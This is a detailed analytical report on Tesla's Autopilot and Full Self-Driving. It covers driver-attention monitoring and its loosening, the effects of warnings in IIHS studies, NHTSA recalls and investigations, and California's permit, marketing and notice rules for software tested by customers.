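Tesla also penalizes repeated inattention. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a driver gets a strike when warnings escalate or come too often. Three strikes cause a "strikeout", which disengages Autopilot and locks the driver out of it. After three or five strikeouts, depending on whether a cabin camera is available, the driver loses Autopilot for a week. Tesla also suspends drivers from FSD, and EVXL's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD Allows Texting While Driving Despite 49-State Ban* (2025) put the threshold at five attention violations.

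Cars of the same model did not always monitor the driver in the same way. One FSD Beta driver interviewed at Delft in 2022 knew that the camera in a Model 3 monitored the driver. But in the Model 3s that Mueller and colleagues studied, which ran software from 2021 and 2022, Autopilot monitored the driver only by measuring torque on the steering wheel.

### Fewer prompts for experienced drivers

Around the start of 2023, a Twitter user suggested that people who had driven more than 10,000 miles with FSD shouldn't have to see alerts about keeping their hands on the wheel. Musk agreed and said an update was coming, and NHTSA began looking into the plan (Bishop, 2023, *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*).

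Exempting drivers after 10,000 miles has some appeal, because they have probably seen more of the software's mistakes than beginners have. But experience can also make drivers complacent, as the Delft interviews found with Autopilot. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month on FSD would need ten months to qualify, and would have driven many of those miles on versions that Tesla had since replaced. The exemption could therefore lead drivers to supervise a new version less closely because they trusted earlier ones.

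### The Autopilot recall of December 2023

Later that year, Tesla had to tighten Autopilot's driver monitoring. NHTSA had opened an investigation in August 2021 into 11 incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles, and expanded it in June 2022. The agency eventually identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024).

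On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, covering models from 2012 to 2023 with Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), the published filing, describes an alleged defect in how the car supervised the driver. According to the filing, the "prominence and scope of the feature's controls" might not be enough to prevent misuse. Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but recalled the cars to settle the investigation.

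Tesla began sending the remedy over the air in package 2023.44.30. It had five parts:

- **Starting Autopilot.** Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With this option on, accidentally overriding the steering also turned off cruise control, so the car slowed noticeably.
- **Junctions.** Away from highways, the car demanded more attention as it approached traffic lights and stop signs.
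- **The first moments.** The car monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- **Suspension.** Drivers who repeatedly had to be locked out lost Autopilot for a week.
- **Visibility.** In the Model 3 and Model Y, warnings became larger and moved higher on the screen.

NHTSA closed the original investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to examine whether the remedy worked. It had already found 20 crashes of cars with the new software. In nine, the car hit a vehicle, person or object ahead. Six involved a loss of grip, and five followed an accidental steering override.

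In that last group, the driver moves the wheel enough to cancel automatic steering but leaves cruise control on, and may not realize that the car has stopped steering. The one-pull option addresses this confusion, but Tesla left it off by default in cars that received the remedy as an update. Drivers had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could switch it on or off while driving.

Twenty crashes do not show that the remedy failed, because two million cars travel very far in four months and they might have crashed more often without the remedy. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the new software. Better reminders would probably do little to prevent some of the crashes, such as those on slippery roads.

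In another test, run with the cabin camera obscured, NHTSA found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Fortune (2024) reported this as a finding about the warnings in general, but it shows only that the remedy added little when the camera was obscured. Philip Koopman, who had also criticized the Safety Score, told Fortune that Tesla had "tried to do the least possible remedy".

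NHTSA also noted that, after the recall, Tesla changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that followed the start of Autopilot, and the length of driving it took into account. Unlike a replaced brake part, a stricter warning can be weakened by a later software update without the owner noticing. NHTSA's letter doesn't say whether Tesla's change made the monitoring stricter or looser, but the agency said it would examine the reasons and effects.

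By 28 January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts all cars that received the software, whether or not their drivers turned on the optional part. NHTSA appears not to have published a decision on the remedy by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began the inquiry.

### Camera monitoring and the texting statement

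With version 12.4 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), in mid-2024, Tesla made the cabin camera the main check on the driver. Drivers no longer had to nudge the wheel regularly as long as the camera detected that they were watching the road. If the camera's view was poor, the car went back to checking for torque on the wheel.

A driver could now keep both hands in their lap for miles without a warning. But Tesla still says that FSD requires an attentive driver with hands on the wheel, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

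Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Tells Tesla Owners To Text And Drive* reports that on 4 December 2025, an owner who had received no warning while looking at a phone asked Musk whether version 14.2.1 of the software allowed this. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." About a month earlier, he had raised with shareholders the idea of texting while driving.

The software seems to have behaved roughly as he described. In Teslarati's *We tested Tesla Full Self-Driving's ability to let you text and drive* (2025), the car allowed phone use without alerts in some conditions but prompted the driver to watch the road in heavy congestion. This was one outlet's test, so it can't establish exactly when the software allowed phone use or whether every car behaved the same way.

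Texting while driving was still illegal in Washington, D.C., and every state except Montana, and EVXL pointed out that the driver, not Tesla, was liable. Drivers had no legal protection just because the car didn't warn them, and Musk's reply did not change Tesla's own instructions.

Traffic levels also don't fully indicate when a driver can safely look away. A car has more to collide with in heavy traffic, but the driver needs to watch just as closely at a nearly empty junction, where the car could still run a red light. A driver who learns that the car gives no attention warnings on quiet roads may conclude that it needs no supervision there.

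In September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transportation secretary about an NBC News report that had identified 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. He asked whether NHTSA had evaluated Tesla's safeguards for when the camera can't see the driver properly. The videos can't show how common it is for people to sleep in moving Teslas, or whether looser prompts contributed. Some drivers deliberately defeat monitoring, so the number of warnings a car gives can understate inattention.

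### Do reminders make drivers pay attention?

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit research group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested this in two studies, each a month long. In both studies, they lent volunteers cars fitted with cameras.

Mueller and colleagues followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove 12,161 miles on Autopilot. The cars issued 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. Only 72 escalated past the silent first stage, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

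| Warnings per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Drivers learned to stop the warnings before they became unpleasant, but did not become more attentive. By the fourth week, they spent about 9 percentage points more of the time around a first-stage warning looking away from the road, and about 9 points more doing other things. The share of that time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 points. They also let go of the wheel about a second sooner after a warning ended than they had in the first week. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, argued in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people will nudge the wheel if they learn that this is what paying attention means.

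The researchers examined behaviour only during warnings and in the ten seconds on either side, so they can't say how attentive drivers were over a whole trip or how they would have behaved without warnings. The drivers were also getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. Tesla changed the software during the study, and the cars ran 12 different packages. The researchers did not test whether any of them affected behaviour.

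Lockouts may work better than reminders. They fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but one driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline mostly reflects one person's behavior. At least five of that driver's lockouts came in the first week, since the other three people had only four in total. Under the suspension rule Tesla added with the recall, this driver would probably have lost Autopilot within days.

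The other study came closer to testing an update. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), in *Rinse and repeat*, lent two Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, to 29 people in turn. During the project, Volvo dealers installed two updates the researchers had not asked for. The first, in June 2017, kept the automatic steering active in more places. The second, in July 2018, added stronger warnings to hold the wheel, with an icon that turned from amber to red and increasingly urgent tones.

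The table shows how much of their highway driving people spent on distracting activities that used their eyes and hands, such as eating or handling a phone.

| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% |
| After the steering update (10) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
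| After both updates (9) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% |

The group with the strongest warnings was by far the most distracted, but this doesn't show that the warnings backfired. The researchers had recruited this group differently, looking for people who drove a lot on highways, and its training had emphasized the system's benefits. Its nine members also drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said the team couldn't be sure that the differences came from the software.

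Still, the stronger warnings did not prevent distraction. They were based on whether the driver's hands were on the wheel, and a driver can hold the wheel with one hand while eating with the other.

An earlier and larger study, NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, found that drivers' use of automation was not related to whether they did other things while driving. It followed 120 drivers for four weeks each, over 70,384 miles with both steering and speed automated. Its results may differ from those of the IIHS studies partly because the studies covered different systems. In the first two Volvo groups, the increase in distraction appeared only after two weeks, so averaging over a whole month could hide some of it. The IIHS studies also had so few drivers that chance differences between people may explain part of the disagreement.

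### What fewer prompts could mean

One defence of looser prompts is that many of the old ones were useless. In about half of the first-stage warnings that Mueller and colleagues could classify, the driver already had a hand on the wheel. The warnings also drew drivers' eyes to the screen. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a first-stage warning but only 56% during it. Replacing these prompts with a camera system that gives no warning while the driver is watching the road could both reduce annoyance and improve attention.

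Annoyance alone is a weaker argument. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, some owners called attention reminders annoying, but the vast majority of those who had received them found them helpful and felt safer with them. Lockouts were less popular, but after hearing their purpose explained, most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer.

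Defenders of looser prompts can also argue that a better system needs less supervision. Suppose a driver misses 1 in 100 of the system's dangerous mistakes with strict prompts and 1 in 10 with loose ones. The driver will miss fewer mistakes per mile only if the new version makes less than a tenth as many dangerous mistakes as the old one. With a fourfold improvement, roughly what the FSD Community Tracker showed between versions 13.2 and 14.2, the driver would miss 2.5 times as many. With the 25-fold improvement that Tesla claims for version 15, the driver would miss 60% fewer. The miss rates are invented, but they show that looser prompts can be dangerous even after a good improvement, though they can be reasonable after a very large one.

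The opposing view is that drivers treat a lack of warnings as information about how much attention the car needs. Mueller and colleagues' volunteers learned within weeks how much inattention Autopilot allowed, and took advantage of it. If an update allows more, drivers will probably find the new limit too. None of these studies tested what happens when a carmaker relaxes its attention prompts. Drivers on version 14.2.1, however, didn't have to infer anything from a lack of warnings, because Tesla's chief executive had told them that texting was sometimes fine.

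The two explanations fit different changes. An update that stops requiring wheel nudges from a driver whose eyes are on the road replaces a poor measure of attention with a better one, while an update that lets the driver look at a phone lowers how much attention is required. The driver gets fewer warnings either way, and could easily mistake the first change for permission to pay less attention.

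Looser monitoring can also make a software version look better than it is. Drivers who are looking at a phone take over less often, so the average distance between disengagements rises. A company that relies on this measure could then take the increase as a reason to loosen the attention prompts again.

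## US officials on owners as road testers

Owners who supervise a new version of FSD also help Tesla find the software's faults. Waymo, Cruise, Argo, Motional and Zoox tested their automated cars in California with trained drivers and reported every crash and disengagement to the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The DMV said it would investigate Tesla over self-driving claims. Then, crickets* (2022). Tesla instead gave its beta to customers, who paid for FSD and stayed responsible for the driving.

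Bryant Walker Smith, an expert on automated-vehicle law at the University of South Carolina, compared test drivers with Tesla's beta users in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (2021). Under California law, a test driver sits in the driver's seat, monitors the car and must be able to take over immediately. Tesla asked much the same of beta users, because the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". But a company can brief paid drivers before each new version and dismiss one who looks at a phone, while it has much less control over a customer driving to work.

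### The NTSB's warning

In February 2021 the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, sent NHTSA comments on its plans for regulating automated cars. He argued that by releasing the beta, Tesla was testing highly automated technology on public roads "with limited oversight or reporting requirements" (NTSB, 2021). He also wrote that NHTSA's hands-off approach posed a potential risk to other road users.

NHTSA had told the NTSB that it would deal with systems like Tesla's by investigating defects, not by writing rules for them. The NTSB called this misguided because it meant waiting for problems to occur. The NTSB could not impose an alternative because it can only investigate and recommend.

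CleanTechnica's *Hey, NTSB, Where's The Evidence Tesla's FSD Beta Is Dangerous?* (2021) objected that the NTSB was holding Tesla to a different standard, because the agency had criticized other companies over actual crashes but Tesla only over a potential risk.

That was a fair description of the evidence, but there was very little of it either way. By March 2021 the beta had covered just over 153,000 miles, too few for a clean record to show that it was safe. Even if there were no crashes over that distance, the true rate could have been as high as one crash in about 51,000 miles, at 95% confidence. By comparison, Tesla's original Safety Score formula predicts one collision in about 1.5 million miles for a driver with a perfect score.

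### What crash investigations show about changing software

The NTSB based its comments on six crash investigations. Four involved partial automation and took place between May 2016 and March 2019. The other two involved a self-driving shuttle in Las Vegas and an Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona.

The NTSB found that the drivers in the Tempe crash and all four partial-automation crashes were distracted and not supervising the automation properly. The Tempe driver was testing the car for Uber, so hiring test drivers does not by itself solve the attention problem. Uber had switched off the car's original collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB therefore wanted authorities to check a developer's whole safety plan before testing began, including how the developer would deal with inattentive drivers.

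A Tesla driver died in a crash in Williston, Florida, while using Autopilot outside the conditions it was designed for. After the crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers in 2017 to restrict their systems to suitable conditions. Tesla replied that such limits did not apply to Level 2 systems, because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". In March 2019, another Tesla driver died in a very similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida.

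According to the NTSB, Level 2 systems can already detect what type of road they are on. Tesla could also change its cars' software remotely, so it could have added the restriction between the two crashes. It chose not to, though the update might have made a difference.

If drivers decide where the system is safe to use, as they do under Tesla's position, they have to decide again after each update, before they have any experience with the new version.

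On 25 October 2021, the NTSB wrote to Tesla that it was "deeply concerned" that the company had not responded to the 2017 recommendations, InsideEVs reported.

The investigations provide little evidence about how drivers adapt when software changes. Sumwalt noted that the comments did not specifically address standards for over-the-air updates. The driver in the Mountain View crash had reportedly discussed a software patch with a friend, but the NTSB's recommendations to NHTSA after that crash concerned driver monitoring, operating limits and collision avoidance.

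Standard crash recorders did not show whether the automation was on, so the NTSB had to work with manufacturers to interpret their proprietary data. It recommended that new cars record the automation's status and control actions before and during a crash. To find out whether an update had contributed to a crash, investigators would also need to know which software version the car was running and how far the driver had driven with it.

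### The confidentiality terms

NHTSA relies partly on drivers' complaints to find defects. In autumn 2021 it learned of reports that Tesla's beta testers had accepted confidentiality terms that discouraged them from sharing negative information about FSD. On 12 October its chief counsel, Ann Carlson, wrote to Tesla that any agreement that might dissuade testers from reporting safety concerns to the agency was "unacceptable". She added that limits on what testers could share publicly were also harmful, because the agency learns from public information too (NHTSA, 2021).

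Carlson attached a legal order requiring sworn answers by 1 November. Tesla had to provide the terms for both customers and employees, explain how testers accepted them, and state whether ordinary Autopilot users had to accept anything similar. A late or incomplete reply could cost Tesla up to $22,992 a day.

Tesla had already dropped the terms. They were missing from version 10.2, released the weekend before, and Musk seemed to confirm the change on Twitter on 11 October, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* (2021). The order therefore did not cause the change, though the press coverage that prompted the order may have. Tesla's sworn answers appear not to be public.

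WhichCar reported that Musk had also admitted that many testers were ignoring the terms. These testers posted their videos anyway, which suggests the terms did less harm than NHTSA feared. The concern remains, though, because what any testers who obeyed the terms saw is unknown.

Employees owned 753 of the 824 cars in the beta in March 2021, and they may have had more reason than customers to stay quiet. John Bernal's dismissal the following year showed that employees who published videos could lose their job as well as access to the software.

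NHTSA owned a Tesla with the FSD option and had tried to earn a good Safety Score, but in January 2022 it had to email Tesla to ask for access to the beta, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla To Give NHTSA Access To FSD Beta After Old Request Surfaces* (2022). By then, more than 50,000 customers' cars had the software.

### Why FSD needed no testing permit

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing autonomous cars on public roads. The DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) applied the permit rules to automation Levels 3 to 5 and excluded driver assistance systems that could not drive without a person's constant control or active monitoring.

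Tesla held a permit to test autonomous cars with human backup drivers, Fortune (2021) reported, but did not use it for customers' cars. It told the DMV that FSD was a Level 2 system. To support this, it wrote in November 2020 that the beta could not recognize or respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather or unmapped roads, among other things, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021).

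A month later, Tesla added in a letter that even the final release of the city-streets feature would stay at Level 2. It promised to get any required permits before releasing Level 3 features to the public. Electrek's *Tesla's communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released* quotes the letter.

Oddly, a company whose software was good enough for Level 3 needed a permit and trained drivers, but untrained customers could supervise weaker software without a permit. The long list of things the beta couldn't handle was a good reason to supervise it carefully, but it also helped exempt the beta from the rules on supervision.

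Notes from a call between Tesla and the California DMV on 9 March 2021, released in the DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021), describe how Tesla was preparing its testers. Tesla had phoned every participant, which was feasible with only 824 cars. It planned to add about 800 more within days and was making a video for the new testers. It would vet them using driving data from their cars, and many would be people existing testers had recommended.

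DMV officials also asked about Musk's prediction that the software would reach Level 5, full automation everywhere, by the end of the year. CJ Moore, an engineer at Tesla, replied that this did not match engineering reality. To reach the higher levels, the software would have to drive roughly one or two million miles between driver interactions.

FSD is still far from meeting that standard. Electrek estimates that version 15 drives 50,000 miles between critical interventions, a twentieth of Moore's lower figure. The two measures may not count the same events, but Moore's "driver interaction" sounds broader than "critical intervention", so a more exact comparison would probably look worse for FSD.

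In April 2021 the DMV urged Tesla to communicate clearly with the public and warned that misunderstanding the technology could have "tragic consequences". It did not ask Tesla to get a permit for the beta.

### Is it a test if the goal is self-driving?

Smith argued that the DMV should classify FSD by its aspirational level, meaning what its developer hopes it will eventually do, rather than its functional level, meaning what the developer thinks it can do now. FSD was functionally driver assistance, but Tesla signaled through the name that it was aiming for self-driving and through "beta" that the system was unfinished. Every self-driving car under development needs a human supervisor at first, so a rule that exempted supervised cars would leave no testing with drivers to regulate.

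Smith also quoted Musk as saying that Tesla ran the public beta because it could not test every hardware configuration in all conditions internally. California allows a manufacturer to designate people other than employees and contractors as test drivers, and Smith thought Tesla had essentially done this with selected customers.

Tesla had a reasonable reply. In its December 2020 letter, it told the DMV that the city-streets feature was a Level 2 product and would remain one, meaning it would always need a driver. But Musk told the public that full autonomy was close, so the dispute depends partly on which of Tesla's statements about its goals to believe.

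In December 2021 Lena Gonzalez, who chaired the state senate's transportation committee, asked the DMV whether the beta endangered the public. She had seen videos in which drivers seemed to narrowly prevent collisions. Gonzalez (2021), in *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Testing*, acknowledged that she did not know whether the videos were authentic or how safe the software was overall.

Steve Gordon, the DMV's director, replied in January 2022 that the department was "revisiting" its decision. Hawkins reports in *California is 'revisiting' Tesla's Full Self-Driving beta in light of 'dangerous' videos* that Gordon cited recent updates, videos of dangerous use, NHTSA's investigations and the opinions of other experts. The updates mattered because the DMV had based its view partly on a demonstration in November 2020, and Tesla had replaced that software several times since.

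DMV officials had also defended their position by citing advice from a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Steven Shladover, an engineer in the group, told the Los Angeles Times that its advice had been purely technical and that its members were not legal experts. He thought Tesla had made clear that it was designing FSD to be autonomous.

Later in 2022 Tesla demonstrated the beta to the DMV again. Tesla tried to exclude outside consultants who had criticized the software, but the DMV refused, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Gave FSD Beta Demo To California DMV*. The DMV appears never to have announced the result of its reconsideration.

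### The marketing case and the 2026 rules

The DMV did reach a decision about what Tesla called its software. InsideEVs reported that the DMV began reviewing Tesla's marketing in May 2021 and accused the company of false advertising in July 2022, but the DMV's own summary dates its accusations to November 2023. Tesla had advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

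After a hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December the California DMV accepted the judge's finding that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). But the DMV permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence, and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

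Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name of FSD. It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided both suspensions, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (17 February 2026). The process had taken nearly five years, during which the software went from an early beta to version 14.

The decision left open whether customers were testing that software. The DMV found the advertising misleading because the cars could not operate autonomously, and it did not require a testing permit for the same reason.

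In April 2026 California adopted new rules on autonomous vehicles that come closer to Smith's view. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines an autonomous vehicle as one "capable or designed with the goal of operating" at Levels 3 to 5. A car can count as a test vehicle even if a person is monitoring it. To classify a car, the DMV may use demonstrations, other regulators' reports and media sources.

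Tesla could still argue that FSD falls outside this definition, because the definition also requires the car to be able to operate without a person's control or monitoring. Under the proposal described in the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), a car designed with that goal would have met this requirement.

Another change between the proposal and the final rules works against Tesla. The proposal defined a test vehicle as one operated "solely by the manufacturer" for testing, which would have excluded customers' cars. The final definition omits those words. The DMV does not appear to have applied the new rules to FSD so far.

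If Tesla came under California's permit rules, it would have to give the state more information about each release. Permit applicants must now name the version of their driving software, so that the California DMV can track risks by version. They no longer have to report every disengagement, because the department concluded that those reports provided little insight into safety. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), they must instead report when a test driver takes over because a failure prevents the system from driving reliably. This avoids penalizing a company for having cautious drivers.

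### California's notice law

Gonzalez also wrote a state law that covers updates. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1398* (2022) requires manufacturers and dealers to give the owner a distinct notice at the time of any update that adds a Level 2 feature. The notice must name the feature and clearly describe its functions and limitations. The law also bans names and marketing that would lead a reasonable person to think a Level 2 car is autonomous. It took effect on 1 January 2023.

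A notice like this could give owners information that release notes leave out. For example, an owner who gets automatic lane changes for the first time would learn where the feature doesn't work before trying it.

However, the duty applies only when an update adds a feature, and most changes that can surprise drivers alter a feature they already have. If version 15 changes how the car turns left but FSD keeps the same name and functions, Tesla probably doesn't have to send a notice. The same is probably true when an update makes a feature perform worse, which is when drivers most need a notice. Even when the law applies, the notice doesn't have to compare the new version with the old one.

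The California DMV's *Consumer Notices for Semiautonomous Vehicles* (2023), a memo to the car trade, explains the duties that apply to new cars but does not mention updates. The omission doesn't change the law, but a dealer or carmaker who relied on the memo alone would not learn that the law also covers updates.

Legislators could close the gap by requiring a notice whenever an update substantially changes how an existing feature behaves. They would then have to define "substantially". If the threshold were too low, owners would get notices every few weeks and soon stop reading them.

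### Tesla's case for testing with customers

Smith pointed out that Tesla owners are on the road mainly to get somewhere, whereas Uber's test cars were there to develop and demonstrate its technology. Since the owners would be on the road anyway, the fair comparison is between an owner supervising FSD and the same owner driving by hand. If the supervised car crashes less, cyclists and pedestrians benefit too, even though the software is unfinished.

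Tesla can also point to its precautions. It started mostly with employees, phoned the first participants, warned them bluntly and widened access over two years. It withdrew the faulty version 10.3 within about a day.

Customers also drive on many more kinds of road than a professional fleet could. The 824 cars in the beta in March 2021 were already in 37 states. If 100,000 owners each used FSD for 10 miles a day, they would cover 9 million miles in nine days, about as many as all the permitted test vehicles in California drove in a year. Within days, Tesla could learn about a rare failure that a small fleet might not encounter for months, and fix it for everyone.

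Other carmakers sell Level 2 systems to customers without training them as test drivers, and the Tempe crash showed that a professional test driver can also be inattentive. Tesla could reasonably object to a permit requirement that applied only to its customers.

This defence is persuasive if owners supervise the car well, but that is its weakest assumption. The NTSB warned that people are generally poor at monitoring automation. A wide release reveals rare failures quickly because many drivers encounter them, so it also depends on many untrained drivers catching them in time.

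### People who never agreed to the test

Owners accepted the beta's warnings, but other road users did not. A cyclist waiting at a junction can't tell whether an approaching Tesla is running FSD, let alone whether it installed a new version the night before. Government Technology reported that California legislators worried about the danger to other drivers, pedestrians, cyclists and scooter riders.

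Taken literally, a requirement for everyone's consent would forbid too much. Nobody asks pedestrians before a learner drives past them, and Waymo didn't ask them before testing its cars. But in both cases a public authority decides on the pedestrians' behalf, sets conditions, and can withdraw permission from a learner or company that breaks them.

Tesla chose the beta's testers, decided when each version was ready and controlled most of the data on how it performed. That control is a more serious objection to the beta than the lack of individual consent, and it remains an objection even if the owners are careful. NHTSA could order a recall if it found a defect, which gave the public some protection, but by then the software was usually already on the road.

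Frequent updates strengthen the objection. A learner who has passed a test will drive in much the same way the next day, but an update may change how an owner's car drives overnight. Even if an authority had approved FSD before its first release in October 2020, that approval would have meant little for the rebuilt version 12.

Regulators could protect the public better without giving up the benefits of testing with customers. For example, they could require Tesla to report miles and crashes for each version during its first two weeks, and to pause the release if crashes exceeded an agreed limit. Crash counts alone would be slow to reveal a dangerous version, though. If 5,000 cars each drove 30 miles a day on the new version, they would cover 2.1 million miles in two weeks. At one crash per million miles, they would average about two crashes, or about four if the version were twice as dangerous.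 But a version no worse than the last would still have four or more crashes about 16% of the time, so regulators would also need data on near misses and late takeovers.

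## Recalls and defect investigations of changing software

NHTSA does not approve FSD versions before Tesla releases them, but it can investigate software already on the road and, if it finds a safety defect, press Tesla to recall the cars. A recall for most car parts means a trip to a workshop, whereas a software recall is largely paperwork, and Tesla may have fixed the car weeks before the owner gets the recall letter.

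### When an update needs a recall

US law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles to notify NHTSA within five working days. The five days start when the company knew or should have known about the defect. The company must also write to the owners and offer a free remedy, which can be a software update.

A company can replace faulty software without the owner noticing, unlike a faulty part such as a brake hose. In late September 2021, Tesla sent an update that helped cars on Autopilot detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, alert the driver and adjust their speed. Tesla had not filed a recall, and NHTSA was already investigating incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles.

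On 12 October, NHTSA (2021) told Tesla in a letter that any manufacturer must file a recall notice if its update mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. It asked whether Tesla would file one for the emergency-light update and, if not, what its technical or legal reasons were. NHTSA posted the letter on its website the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices* (2021).

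Under this rule, the outcome depends on whether the old software was defective. Tesla could have argued that detecting emergency lights was a new ability and that the cars were not defective without it. NHTSA asked Tesla to reassess each incident as if the car had had the update at the time. This is a sensible test of that argument but not a decisive one, because older airbags aren't all defective just because a better airbag would have saved people in older cars.

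Companies might hold back safety improvements if every one required a recall. But if they could fix dangerous software without a recall, owners might never learn what the old version did wrong. A driver who knows that the car used to miss parked fire engines at night has a reason to be careful around them until there is good evidence that the new version detects them.

Tesla appears never to have filed a recall for the emergency-light update. The investigation ended two years later with a recall of two million cars over Autopilot's driver monitoring.

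### Version 10.3 and the false braking

Late on Saturday, 23 October 2021, Tesla sent version 10.3 to owners in the beta. By the next morning, some were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update* quoted owners' descriptions, including "terrifying" and "almost undrivable".

According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the fault was in the communication between two chips in the car's computer. One of them sleeps while the car is parked in certain modes, such as Sentry Mode, a security feature. When the car woke up, the chips could lose contact, which made the neural networks that process video run less consistently. This sometimes caused the software to miscalculate the speed of nearby vehicles and brake when no collision was about to happen.

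On Sunday, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it restored earlier software, turned off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking, or did both. By the evening, its engineers had reproduced the fault and written a replacement, which they tested overnight and began sending out on Monday morning. Tesla decided on a recall on Tuesday and filed it on Friday, 29 October. It reported in this first filing that all but 17 of the cars already had the fix. The recall's final count was 11,728 cars, with no known crashes or injuries.

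Over-the-air updating worked well here, repairing nearly 12,000 cars within a week, which no workshop could have done. But the fault had also reached all of those cars through an over-the-air update.

Tesla received only 39 reports from customers, about one for every 300 cars. The fault depended on how the car had been parked, so many owners may have driven all day Sunday without noticing anything. Others could have had a car that braked for no reason, then one without emergency braking, then a repaired one, all within two days. Drivers who counted on emergency braking as a backstop needed in particular to know when it was unavailable, and Tesla's report does not mention how it told them.

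Tesla planned to send the owners' letters on 28 December, nine weeks after the fix. Most owners had used the software described in the letters for less than two days.

### Rolling stops

The second recall, 22V-037, concerned the rolling stop, which worked as Tesla intended. Tesla's report to NHTSA lists seven conditions for a rolling stop, including good visibility and a speed limit of 30 mph or less on every road into the junction.

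Tesla met NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the feature. It decided on a recall on 20 January and filed it a week later, covering 53,822 cars. Tesla knew of no collisions. As the remedy, it would disable the feature through an update starting in early February.

A defect in the legal sense therefore doesn't have to be a malfunction. Tesla had designed the behaviour, owners had chosen it, and it had been in cars for 15 months. Its conditions were probably strict enough to prevent most collisions, as long as the cameras detected every cyclist. But NHTSA's objection is understandable, because people crossing at a stop sign expect cars to stop.

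The owners' letter described the behaviour precisely, but Tesla planned to mail it on 28 March, about seven weeks after the first cars were due to change. Anyone who relied on the letter would have encountered the new behaviour at a junction before reading about it.

### FSD Beta at junctions

The third recall covered every car with FSD Beta, 362,758 in all. Fortune called it the most serious action yet against Tesla. In Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), the company lists four situations in which the software might break traffic laws "or customs" before some drivers stepped in:

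- driving through certain junctions on a traffic light that had been yellow for some time;
- stopping too briefly at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was there;
- adjusting its speed where the limit changes;
- leaving a turn-only lane to carry straight on.

NHTSA had raised these concerns on 25 January 2023 and asked for a recall. After several meetings, Tesla agreed on 7 February "out of an abundance of caution", but said it disagreed with the agency's analysis. Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related, though the earliest dated from May 2019, well before the beta existed, and it knew of no injuries or deaths.

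Tesla promised an update "in the coming weeks" that would "improve" how the car handled the four situations. This remedy was much vaguer than the other two. An owner could check in one morning whether the car still rolled through stop signs, but it was harder for anyone to tell whether it handled yellow lights better, or how much improvement would fix the defect.

| Recall | Cars | Defect | Remedy | Owners' letters planned |
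|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21V-846 | 11,728 | False warnings and braking | New software from 25 October 2021 | 28 December 2021 |
| 22V-037 | 53,822 | Rolling through all-way stops | Feature disabled from early February 2022 | 28 March 2022 |
| 23V-085 | 362,758 | Conduct in four road situations | "Improved" behaviour, expected within weeks of 15 February 2023 | 15 April 2023 |

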